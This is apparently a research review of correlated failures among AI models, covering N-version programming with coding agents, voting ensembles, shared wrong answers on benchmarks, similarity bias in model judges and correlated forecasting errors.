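In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) tested all 364 possible trios of 14 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Most trios were less accurate under majority voting than their best member. Averaging the models' scores before choosing a label worked better, because a high score from one model can then outweigh lower scores from the other two. In another test, they drew 11 networks with shared weights from one larger network. Combining three of these improved accuracy by less than 0.04%, about what one would expect from the theory for such closely related networks. Rosales and colleagues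 based their case for diversity on Littlewood and Miller's theory but overstated it, writing that different difficulty functions lead to negatively correlated failures, when the theory shows only that the correlation can be negative.

Similar inputs can make models fail together as much as similar methods can. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) built eight models of house prices, each omitting a different variable, and found that models with similar variables made similar errors.

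Later work has extended the approach to malware detection and vehicle perception. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) adapts the overlap measures to images with many objects, where a system can detect a pedestrian and miss a bicycle. It also sets limits for any voting rule, which cannot recover an object that every model gets wrong and should never lose one that every model gets right. By the same reasoning, any sensible rule for the three models that classify digits would have an accuracy between 95.61% and 99.34%. The majority vote reached 98.07%, which left room for a better rule.

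### A few related models are not a random sample

The formulas for different models assume that each is drawn independently from the population. Real collections contain many related models, such as successive releases from one company, several sizes of the same design, and fine-tuned copies of the same public weights. These connections are not always visible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

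The two-level formula can accommodate relatives. If two models m and n come from the population together instead of separately, then

P(both fail) = E[θ²] + E[Cov(p_m(x), p_n(x))]

where the covariance is over the pairs of models that might be chosen. It is zero for independent draws, and for a model paired with itself it equals the variance in the earlier formula. Closely related models fall in between. In the worked example, a pair with half the maximum covariance would fail together on 2,051 demands per million, compared with 1,601 for unrelated models and 2,501 for repeats.

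The theory also assumes that each model answers without seeing the others' output, just as separate teams of programmers worked independently. If one model reads another's draft, it can repeat an error in that draft, and their failures are no longer independent even on a fixed demand.

A researcher can put thousands of questions to dozens of AI models and repeat each question to estimate p_m(x), which was impossible with three commissioned programs. But asking more questions does not make the sample of models more representative. If five of the nine models in a study descend from the same base model and inherit its mistakes, the estimate of θ will be at least 5/9 on every question the base model gets wrong. Those five models will also win every majority vote in which they agree.

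## Experiments with programs written by AI

Programming is a convenient task for comparing AI models with people, because both can work from the same specification and their programs can be run on the same tests. Several research groups made this comparison in 2026. They checked whether programs written by AI models fail together, how much redundancy helps, and whether programs from different models do better together than several programs from one model.

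### Repeating Knight–Leveson with coding agents

A coding agent is a language model set up to read files, run code and correct its own work. Ron and colleagues used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them. Each model wrote the Launch Interceptor program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, giving 69 combinations of agent, model and language. Every agent received Knight and Leveson's specification word for word, a function for comparing decimal numbers and 15 worked examples, but no advice about algorithms.

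Forty-eight programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Of the other 21, twelve were not delivered in the required form, five crashed and four gave a wrong output. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to fix these failures. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 passing programs on one million random demands and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. As in 1986, an error in any of the 241 output values counted as a failure.

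Most of the programs did well. Twenty-seven never failed, compared with six of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the average program failed on 387 demands in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 429 demands, when 115 such demands would be expected if the failures were independent.

One bad program lowers that ratio of 3.7, which is well below the factor of ten among the student programs. The worst version failed on 10,469 demands, so it would often have failed alongside others by chance, which raises the expected count. Among the Rust programs alone, independence predicts 5 joint failures, but there were 419. The Python and Pascal programs also had 419 each. (Shape of Code recounted the data and got between 424 and 426, a negligible difference.) The matching counts in three languages probably have a single cause.

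### One mistake about circles

Most of the faulty programs went wrong on the same two of the fifteen launch conditions. Both test whether three nonconsecutive radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the points and compares its radius with the limit. Many agents instead used the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles differ only when the points form a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees. The smallest enclosing circle then has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but their circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. If the limit is 2.2, a program with this fault reports that the points do not fit.

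Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a rarer fault, where the specification allows two equivalent ways of measuring an angle, which give different answers when the angle is very close to the threshold. But the circle condition has only one reasonable reading. The agents made the same mathematical mistake in that condition, much as four of Knight and Leveson's students compared cosines instead of angles.

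Judging from the published counts, 18 of the 48 programs appear to have shared the mistake and failed on all 419 demands. In 121 pairs of versions, both members failed on exactly the same demands. Sixteen versions with identical failures would account for 120 of these pairs, and two versions that share a rarer fault would account for the last. If the sixteen failed only on the 419 demands, and two less reliable versions failed on those and others, the totals match the 429 coincident failures and the averages that Ron and colleagues report for single versions and for groups of three. The 18 programs came from different agent systems and all three languages. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, θ was about 0.375 on 0.04% of demands.

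### What the vote gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 versions and counted the demands on which at least two members were wrong. The average trio failed on 131 demands per million, about a third as often as a single version, and 11,844 trios never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

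They do not calculate how often a trio of independent versions would have failed, but it can be worked out from their figures. Independence predicts 115 joint failures across all pairs of versions, and each pair belongs to 46 of the 17,296 trios. The average trio would therefore fail about 115 × 46 / 17,296 = 0.3 times in a million. The real trios failed more than 400 times as often.

The next table uses the reconstruction above to split the averages by cause.

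| Average failures per million demands | One version | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 versions | 387 | 131 |
| On the 419 demands with the circle mistake | 157 | 131 |
| On all other demands | 230 | less than 0.1 |
| All 48 versions, if failures were independent | 387 | 0.3 |
| The 47 versions without the worst one | 173 | 123 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures that versions did not share, most of which came from a single bad program. It removed only a sixth of the failures due to the circle mistake, because almost a third of all trios contain at least two programs that make that mistake. Without the worst program, voting would have reduced failures by less than 30%.

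Voting cut failures by a factor of 3 for the agents' programs and by a factor of 19 for the students' programs, which were individually less reliable. The two experiments generated demands differently, so the factors are not strictly comparable, but the more reliable programs gained less from redundancy in this comparison.

The 27 programs that never failed also weaken the case for voting. A program picked at random has a 56% chance of being one of them, and a random trio has a 68% chance of never failing. Anyone with a trusted reference program and time for a million tests could discard the other 21 programs and run just one of the 27. The conclusion in favor of voting therefore applies mainly to people without such a reference. They might gain more from comparing versions than from voting. In 85% of the trios that fail on the 419 demands, one version is right and disagrees with the other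 two. An alarm at any disagreement would catch these cases, and a tester who investigated one would find the mistake.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

One specification with one dominant mistake cannot show how common such mistakes are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied many more tasks, with far fewer tests per task. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 models and asked for solutions in five languages, using three prompting styles: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination produced five programs. About 59% of the programs passed three basic tests and stayed in the study.

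Each problem had about 10 ordinary tests and 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average by chance. On the ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than that.

The average pair scored 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures coincide more on difficult inputs. But a pair's score is the correlation between its failures multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so it grows as tests are added. Equally correlated pairs would score about one and a half times as high on the 21 edge cases as on the 10 ordinary tests, which would explain most of the increase. The higher score on edge cases is therefore weaker evidence for the prediction about hard inputs than it appears.

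To compare ways of combining programs, Nogueira and colleagues define *redundancy effectiveness*, the share of the gain promised by independence that a vote actually delivers. For one group of programs and one problem, let a be the proportion of members that pass every test. Let v be 1 if the majority is right on every test and 0 otherwise. Finally, let r be the probability that the majority would be right on every test if each program kept its overall failure rate but its failures fell on tests at random. Over many groups and problems,

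redundancy effectiveness = sum of (v − a) / sum of (r − a)

Suppose single programs solve 88% of problems, a vote among them solves 91%, and the vote would solve 95% if the programs failed independently. The vote gains 3 of a possible 7 points, so its effectiveness is 0.43. The independence baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so any variation in difficulty lowers the score, as variation in θ does in the Eckhardt–Lee model.

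| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two prompting styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped less, and mixing prompting styles hardly helped at all. With three versions, all twelve models did better when combined with other models than with repeats of themselves, which supports the prediction that different models fail together less than repeats of one. Even mixed models gave less than half the benefit that independent failures would have given, and using five versions instead of three did not increase that share.

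Nogueira and colleagues report that voting raised average reliability only slightly in absolute terms, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with their other counts, which imply that about 68% of the programs that stayed in the study passed every test. Comparisons between rows of the table are safer to use than the absolute values.

No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, while the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Machida's digit classifiers showed a similar pattern, because weaker members can outvote the strongest one when it is right. The pairing with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. At the other extreme, votes of five programs from Ministral-3-14b and Qwen2.5-Coder-7b did worse than the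 programs alone. The study left out the largest models of its time, so it does not show whether voting would help several equally strong leading models.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems to find out why they failed. In one problem, 254 programs used a slow loop where a direct formula exists, so they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none. Another problem required judging how values connect on a grid. There, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same cause, which was that they used only totals such as the grid's dimensions.

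Nogueira and colleagues describe such variety as an illusion of diversity. But a vote fails only when enough programs fail on the same input, so programs that share a misconception can still outvote each other's errors if it affects them on different inputs. The main concern is that 30 tests sample very few of the possible inputs. Two programs that ignore the layout of a grid may fail together on many grids that the tests did not include.

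### Pairing AI programs with human ones

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, used the same contest archive as van der Meulen. People wrote the programs in that archive before language models could have helped them. The researchers had 14 models write thousands more programs for three of the same problems, then combined the programs in one-out-of-two systems. They measured the improvement by dividing the average failure probability of a single program by that of a pair. If failures are independent, this ratio is one divided by the failure probability of a single program.

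| Problem and average failure probability | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, one in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, one in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairs of programs drawn from the whole AI pool failed together more often than independence predicts on all three problems. Whether they did better than human pairs depended on the problem and on how reliable the programs were. Pairs of one human and one AI program usually did best, and in some pools of programs for the 3n+1 problem they failed together less often than independence predicts.

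The reason is clearest in 3n+1, the problem in which many programmers forgot that the first number, i, can be larger than the second, j. About 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, compared with about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. This is exactly the number of cases in which i is larger than j in the range of inputs that Almeida and colleagues used. The commercial models rarely forgot to handle this case, while the smaller models that the researchers ran themselves failed on these tests about as often as people did. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, people and commercial models had different difficulty functions. However, the problem and its solutions have been online for years, so the commercial models may have learned about this common mistake.

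On the third problem, Factors and Factorials, programs from commercial models failed often on 98 of the 99 tests, apparently because they got details of the output format wrong. Human programs mostly avoided these errors. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, had little effect on the results for this problem. On the other two problems, it made pairs of AI programs more diverse, but fewer of the programs worked at all.

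Using two programming languages also helped. Pairing AI programs for 3n+1, one in C++ and one in Java, improved reliability by a factor of 44,378 at an average failure probability of one in 20,000. This is more than twice the improvement that independent failures would give. The result may not contradict Ron and colleagues, whose circle mistake appeared in every language, because Almeida and colleagues reached such low failure rates by discarding the worst programs until most of those left had no known fault. The few remaining faults then determine the improvement, and programs in the two languages may happen to have different ones.

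Almeida and colleagues themselves warn that these ratios can mislead. Pairing human programs with those of the smaller models appeared to improve reliability by a factor of 2.9 million, although the human program supplied nearly all of the pair's reliability. Large ratios in a one-out-of-two system also do not carry over to a system that votes.

### Making AI programs differ on purpose

The circle mistake and the slow loop suggest that models tend to choose the same approach. Jangra and Muresan (2026) measured this tendency in *DivAlgo* by collecting 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems from each of 24 models. They scored the variety of the correct solutions as a rough count of distinct algorithms. Human solutions scored 14.3, and those of the most varied model scored 4.8. The models also favored whichever of two algorithms was more popular with people.

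Jangra and Muresan's score, which counts algorithms, rose only to 6.7 when they pooled all 24 models. It rose to 8.8 when they repeatedly asked one model for a solution unlike its previous ones. Repeated prompting therefore seems an easy way to get more varied algorithms, but they did not measure how often the programs failed together. When Nogueira and colleagues asked models for unconventional solutions, the programs failed together about as often as they did without that request.

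An older project, *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), had a language model rewrite 30 C functions from cryptography and multimedia software, sometimes in another programming language. A formal checker then had to prove each variant equivalent to the original. This produced 234 equivalent variants, 126 of which still differed after compilation. Running several variants side by side protects against compiler bugs, since a compiler that mistranslates one will often translate another correctly. It cannot protect against a mistake in the original function, because every equivalent variant repeats it.

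Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried to make a model's own errors less alike. They worked with formal specifications, logical formulas that state which outputs are acceptable for each input. A computer can check a program against such a formula, but if a language model wrote the formula, it may be wrong too. Voting among repeated attempts does not always help. On one task, 8 of 30 attempts made the same mistake and only 5 were correct, so the most common answer was wrong.

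The method starts with ten draft specifications from the model. An algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments and uses these as the vocabulary of two small languages. It chooses the fragments so that both languages can express every draft, but never with the same structure. The model then writes ten specifications in each language. The system accepts a specification only if a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, proves it equivalent to one in the other language. Making the model build the formula differently is meant to make it less likely to repeat its mistake.

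Dai and colleagues tested two models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. They counted how often two wrong specifications were equivalent, and therefore the same wrong answer.

| Benchmark | Both in one ordinary language | One in each special language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short programming tasks) | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder contest problems) | 10.1% | 5.7% |

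Identical errors became less common on both benchmarks, though the reduction on the first was small. The measure covers only pairs in which both specifications are wrong, so it doesn't show whether the model was wrong on fewer tasks. The specifications in the two languages also come from the same drafts, so a misunderstanding shared by all the drafts can appear in both.

The specifications that the method accepted were correct more often than those chosen by voting, but it accepted far fewer. It gave an answer on 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. Some of its higher accuracy may come from answering the easier tasks. But it could not have answered many more tasks correctly, because the drafts contained a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

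Disagreement between the languages can usefully reveal an ambiguity for the user to resolve. One task is to check whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word, but the description does not say what to do if the second word is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false", while in the other all ten required "true". Because the specifications within each language mostly agreed, the ambiguity became clear only when the two languages were compared.

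A related method varies the problem instead of the language. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai et al., 2025) transforms a problem into another whose correct solutions correspond to those of the original. Wrong programs for the two problems are then unlikely to correspond in the same way.

### What the three designs can show

Of the three main designs, only the experiment with coding agents can detect rare joint failures. A suite of 30 tests would almost certainly miss a fault that affects 419 demands in a million. But nearly all the evidence of joint failure comes from one mistake on one specification, and another specification might have produced none or several. Ron and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so they cannot tell whether a model makes the circle mistake every time or made it by chance in that run. The original specification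 and the published analyses of its faults were available long before anyone trained these models, which could have helped the agents avoid some of the students' errors.

The 12-model study is better suited to comparing ways of building an ensemble, because it repeats each comparison over 224 problems. It cannot show how often an ensemble would fail in use, because Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that were too easy or too hard for earlier AI programs, and their tests are not a sample from any demand profile.

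The experiment with two languages comes closest to testing a cause, since it changes how a model must express its answer but keeps the model and the task the same. Dai and colleagues also tried a version that built each language from half of the drafts and did not require the two languages to have different structures. It performed worse, so using two languages is not enough by itself. But this version changed several things at once, so the result does not show that different structure alone produced the benefit.

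None of the three experiments tested whether models with more training data in common fail together more often, so they don't show that shared data made the failures coincide. Nogueira and colleagues argue that memorized solutions are unlikely to explain their results, because the strongest models had the least correlated failures.

### One model testing another's program

In an October 2026 experiment, Sion and April (*Who Verifies the Builder?*, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services and tests for them. They then asked the same model, in a fresh session without its earlier work, to write further tests, first from the specification alone and then after reading the program. For comparison, they had GPT-5.5 write further tests in the same way. The programs were all correct, so the researchers measured each set of tests by how many of 46 planted faults it caught, averaged over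 five runs.

The fresh session's tests caught 95% of the faults, while the original author's tests and GPT-5.5's tests each caught 85%. Sion and April had registered both comparisons with the fresh session in advance, and both differences were statistically significant.

An AI's tests of its own program tended to miss details that the program handled correctly. In one service, a key that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to the user, not the login session. The program got this right. The AI's own tests never checked it, but tests from a fresh AI session sometimes did.

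A tester from another company may still be useful despite this result. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task or done less work on it, since it used little more than half as many tokens. They also reported what each set of tests caught separately, but not how many faults the author's tests and GPT-5.5's would have caught together. A weaker tester can catch faults that a stronger one misses, as happened in the railway-signalling experiment. On one of the three services, the author's tests and the fresh session's missed the same one of the 15 faults in every run and caught the other 14.

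## Measurements of shared errors in language models' answers

Multiple-choice tests record which wrong answer a model chose, so researchers can tell whether models that missed the same question chose the same wrong answer. Some public leaderboards publish every model's answer to every question, which lets researchers compare hundreds of models without running them.

### How often two models choose the same wrong option

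In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions on academic subjects, many with ten options. For each pair, Bradley counted how often the two models chose the same option on questions they both got wrong. If a question has k options and two models pick at random among the wrong ones, they match with probability 1/(k − 1). All 666 pairs matched more often than that, by at least 3 standard deviations and typically by 13.

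Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from Stanford University's HELM leaderboard. HELM's 14,042 questions have four options each. When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. On Hugging Face's 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. The Hugging Face average is lower but further above chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict when both were wrong.

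Random picking is a weak standard of comparison because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If everyone who gets a question wrong chooses among the three wrong options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two models choosing independently would match with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, which is close to 60%. Agreement above one third shows that models tend to choose the same wrong options, but people might tend to choose them too.

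Elliot Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The errors of two average-quality models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the researchers' ratings, because a rating of theirs that is too high or too low shifts every model's error in the same direction.

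### Developer, architecture and accuracy

To see which models share the most errors, Elliot Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic with the others held fixed. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture, such as Llama or Qwen2, raised it by 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. (HELM has no consistent record of architecture, since many of its models are proprietary.)

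Accuracy mattered more on HELM. The regression includes each model's accuracy and the product of the two, measured in standard deviations from the average. Its coefficients give these predictions for two models from different developers, and with different architectures on Hugging Face:

| Accuracy of the two models | Same wrong option, Hugging Face | Same wrong option, HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | 44.8% | 73.8% |
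| Both average | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Both one standard deviation below average | 39.4% | 51.9% |
| One above and one below | 37.6% | 57.5% |

On HELM, replacing two average models with two good ones should raise agreement on wrong answers by nearly 14 points. Choosing the two good models from different companies offsets about 2 of those points.

The characteristics in the regression explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. Many of the 349 models on Hugging Face are individual users' modifications of a few open models, so the pool is less varied than its size suggests.

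### A measure that uses every question

Agreement on wrong answers does not reflect how often both models are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure that covers all the questions.

CAPA builds on an older measure, error consistency, which researchers had used to compare image classifiers with people. Suppose two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share of questions equal to

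c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If the observed share is c_obs, error consistency is

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Error consistency is two models' agreement beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model is. CAPA uses the same formula but calculates agreement from the probability each model gives to each option, rather than from whether its answer is right or wrong.

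Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two models and two questions, each with two options:

| Question | Model 1: right option, wrong option | Model 2: right option, wrong option | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| Second | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56 |

If each model drew its answers from these probabilities, the two would agree 61% of the time. Each gives the right option an average probability of 0.55, so independent models would agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or 0.21. When a question has more than two options, the formula divides the 0.45² term by the number of wrong options, because two models that err independently may choose different wrong options.

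Error consistency for this pair would be 1, since both models give the highest probability to the right option on the first question and to the wrong one on the second. CAPA would also be 1 if each model put all its probability on those options. CAPA can therefore rise because models become more confident, even if their top answers stay the same.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. On both tests, average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. Measures that ignore the models' confidence showed the same trend, so confidence alone does not explain it.

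The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. In a smaller comparison, Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 models of similar size and accuracy had a CAPA of 0.04 before instruction tuning and 0.17 after. For Falcon3 and Mistral, CAPA rose from 0.02 to 0.16. This is more direct evidence that post-training makes different developers' models err alike than the earlier studies of metaphors and preferences provided, although tuning may also have made the models more confident.

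The same comparison included a Falcon3 model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture that most language models use. It was more similar to the Falcon3 transformer than to the Llama or Mistral transformers, both before and after tuning. Its developer's data and training methods may therefore have mattered more than its architecture, but one such model is weak evidence.

### Judges that share the errors they are judging

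Shared errors distort the marks when one model judges another's answers. In the simplest arrangement, the judge answers each question itself and marks another model correct whenever their answers match. The judged accuracy is then too high by

P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(the model is right and the judge is wrong)

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the model on 60%, and both are right on 55%. The model is then right and the judge wrong on 5% of questions, and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on one third of that 15%, or 5% of all questions, the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, and the judged accuracy equals the true 60%. If they give the same wrong answer on 9% of all questions, the judged accuracy is 64%.

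Elliot Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used leading models as judges on both leaderboards. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had itself answered incorrectly.

In practice, a judge usually reads an answer and decides whether it is correct. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without showing the judges the options or the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity as measured by CAPA. Much of this correlation arises because more accurate models earn higher scores and also resemble the judges more. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was between 0.35 and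 0.65, depending on the judge.

Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. A judge is therefore most likely to accept a wrong answer from a model similar to itself. This is the positive covariance that Ghanem expected between a model that writes code and one that checks it.

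### Forecasts scored against the same outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a forecasting study by Theodor Spiro published in May 2026, reports one of the highest correlations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models work as a single oracle with some noise.

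This way of measuring error creates correlation even between perfect forecasters. If three forecasters all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are all −0.5 when it lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 1 even though 50% was the right forecast.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 0.77 arises in this way. Metaculus also publishes a combined forecast from its human users, which can stand in for the best available forecast. Each model's error then has two parts:

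forecast − outcome = (forecast − crowd forecast) + (crowd forecast − outcome)

The second part is the same for every model. Its mean square, 0.084, is the crowd's Brier score, the standard measure of squared forecasting error. The models' Brier scores were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. Subtracting the square of each model's average error from its Brier score gives error variances of 0.169, 0.156 and 0.162.

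If the models' departures from the crowd forecast were unrelated to each other and to the crowd's own error, the covariance between any two models' errors would be about 0.084. Their correlation would be 0.084 divided by roughly 0.16, or about 0.52. Two thirds of the reported figure could therefore come from scoring all the forecasts against the same outcomes. The same calculation still implies a substantial correlation, about 0.5, between the models' departures from the crowd.

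The estimate depends on how close the crowd's forecasts were to the best possible ones. It overstates the share of the correlation that comes from unpredictable outcomes if the crowd and the models made the same avoidable mistakes. It understates that share if the crowd had news that the models lacked, because the outcomes were then less predictable for the models. The models may also have seen some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks and found a slightly higher mean correlation, 0.78, without them.

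Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. The comparison is unreliable unless the humans answered similar questions, because the effect of the shared outcome depends on how predictable the questions are. Two human forecasters who each had a Brier score of 0.15 on these 568 questions could also have a correlation above 0.5 because of the shared outcomes.

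All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is a more direct sign of shared error than correlation. Correlation does not capture this overestimate because it measures variation around each model's own average. Averaging the three forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

### Predicting shared errors from how models write

If ordinary text could reveal which models fail together, a developer could choose an ensemble without testing every pair on the task. In September 2026, Tieman and Markou reported trying this with 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to measure how similar two models' responses were.

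A compressor shortens text by exploiting patterns, so two similar texts compress better together than separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

A low value means one text makes the other easier to compress. But texts can also seem alike because they use the same characters in similar proportions. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances did not predict.

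Each model answered the questions in ten benchmarks five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The shared-error rate is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer divided by the number with at least one wrong answer. Suppose one model gives the wrong answer B three times and the right answer twice, while the other gives B four times and the right answer once. Twelve pairs share the wrong answer and two are both right, so the rate is 12/23, or 52%.

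The adjustment for chance uses the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to these questions match. Unlike the one-third baseline, it therefore accounts for tempting wrong options. But it assumes that the two models' errors are spread independently over the questions, so models can still score above chance because some questions are hard for all of them.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer errors. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. The chance-adjusted rate of shared errors fell from 0.167 in the group of pairs that wrote most similarly to 0.086 in the group that wrote most differently. Similarity of meaning alone barely predicted shared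 errors.

The relationship is too weak to identify safe pairs. A rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. The result also depends on the shuffling step, since the uncorrected distance correlated slightly in the opposite direction. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models that write differently makes an ensemble more reliable.

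### Why these figures are not joint failure probabilities

None of these figures, including the 60% and the 0.77, is the probability that a second model fails when the first one does. Each would have to be combined with further information to work out how often two models fail together.

| Figure | What it describes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 42% | Same wrong option, on questions both models got wrong | How often both are wrong |
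| CAPA | Agreement beyond chance, on right and wrong answers | Each model's failure probability |
| 0.77 | Correlation between forecasting errors | A rule for which forecasts count as failures |
| 0.167 and 0.086 | Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong, adjusted for chance | The unadjusted rate, and how often at least one is wrong |

The probability that two models give the same wrong answer is the probability that both are wrong multiplied by the probability that their answers match when both are wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and give matching answers on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. They share a wrong answer on no questions if their errors never coincide, on 2.4% if their errors are independent, and on 12% if they fail on exactly the same questions. A one-out-of-two system fails whenever both models are wrong, whether or not their answers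 match, so the 60% does not affect its failure rate.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, the two models from different companies with almost identical wrong answers, were wrong together on about 22% of HELM's questions. Palmyra's total error rate was also about 22%, so adding text-unicorn would have provided almost no protection against Palmyra's errors.

Pairs of models with the same CAPA value can also be wrong together at very different rates. For example, if two models answer two-option questions with full confidence and have a CAPA of 0.2, they are both wrong on 30% of questions when each is wrong on half, but on only 2.8% when each is wrong on 10%.

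As in the Eckhardt–Lee model, knowing how often each pair of models fails together is not enough to determine how often a larger group does. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions from one set and 6 of 200 from a harder one, about 3% in each case. A standard statistical model with a single shared cause of error, fitted to the average correlation between pairs, predicted far fewer of these shared failures. The counts are small, but the gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each provider.

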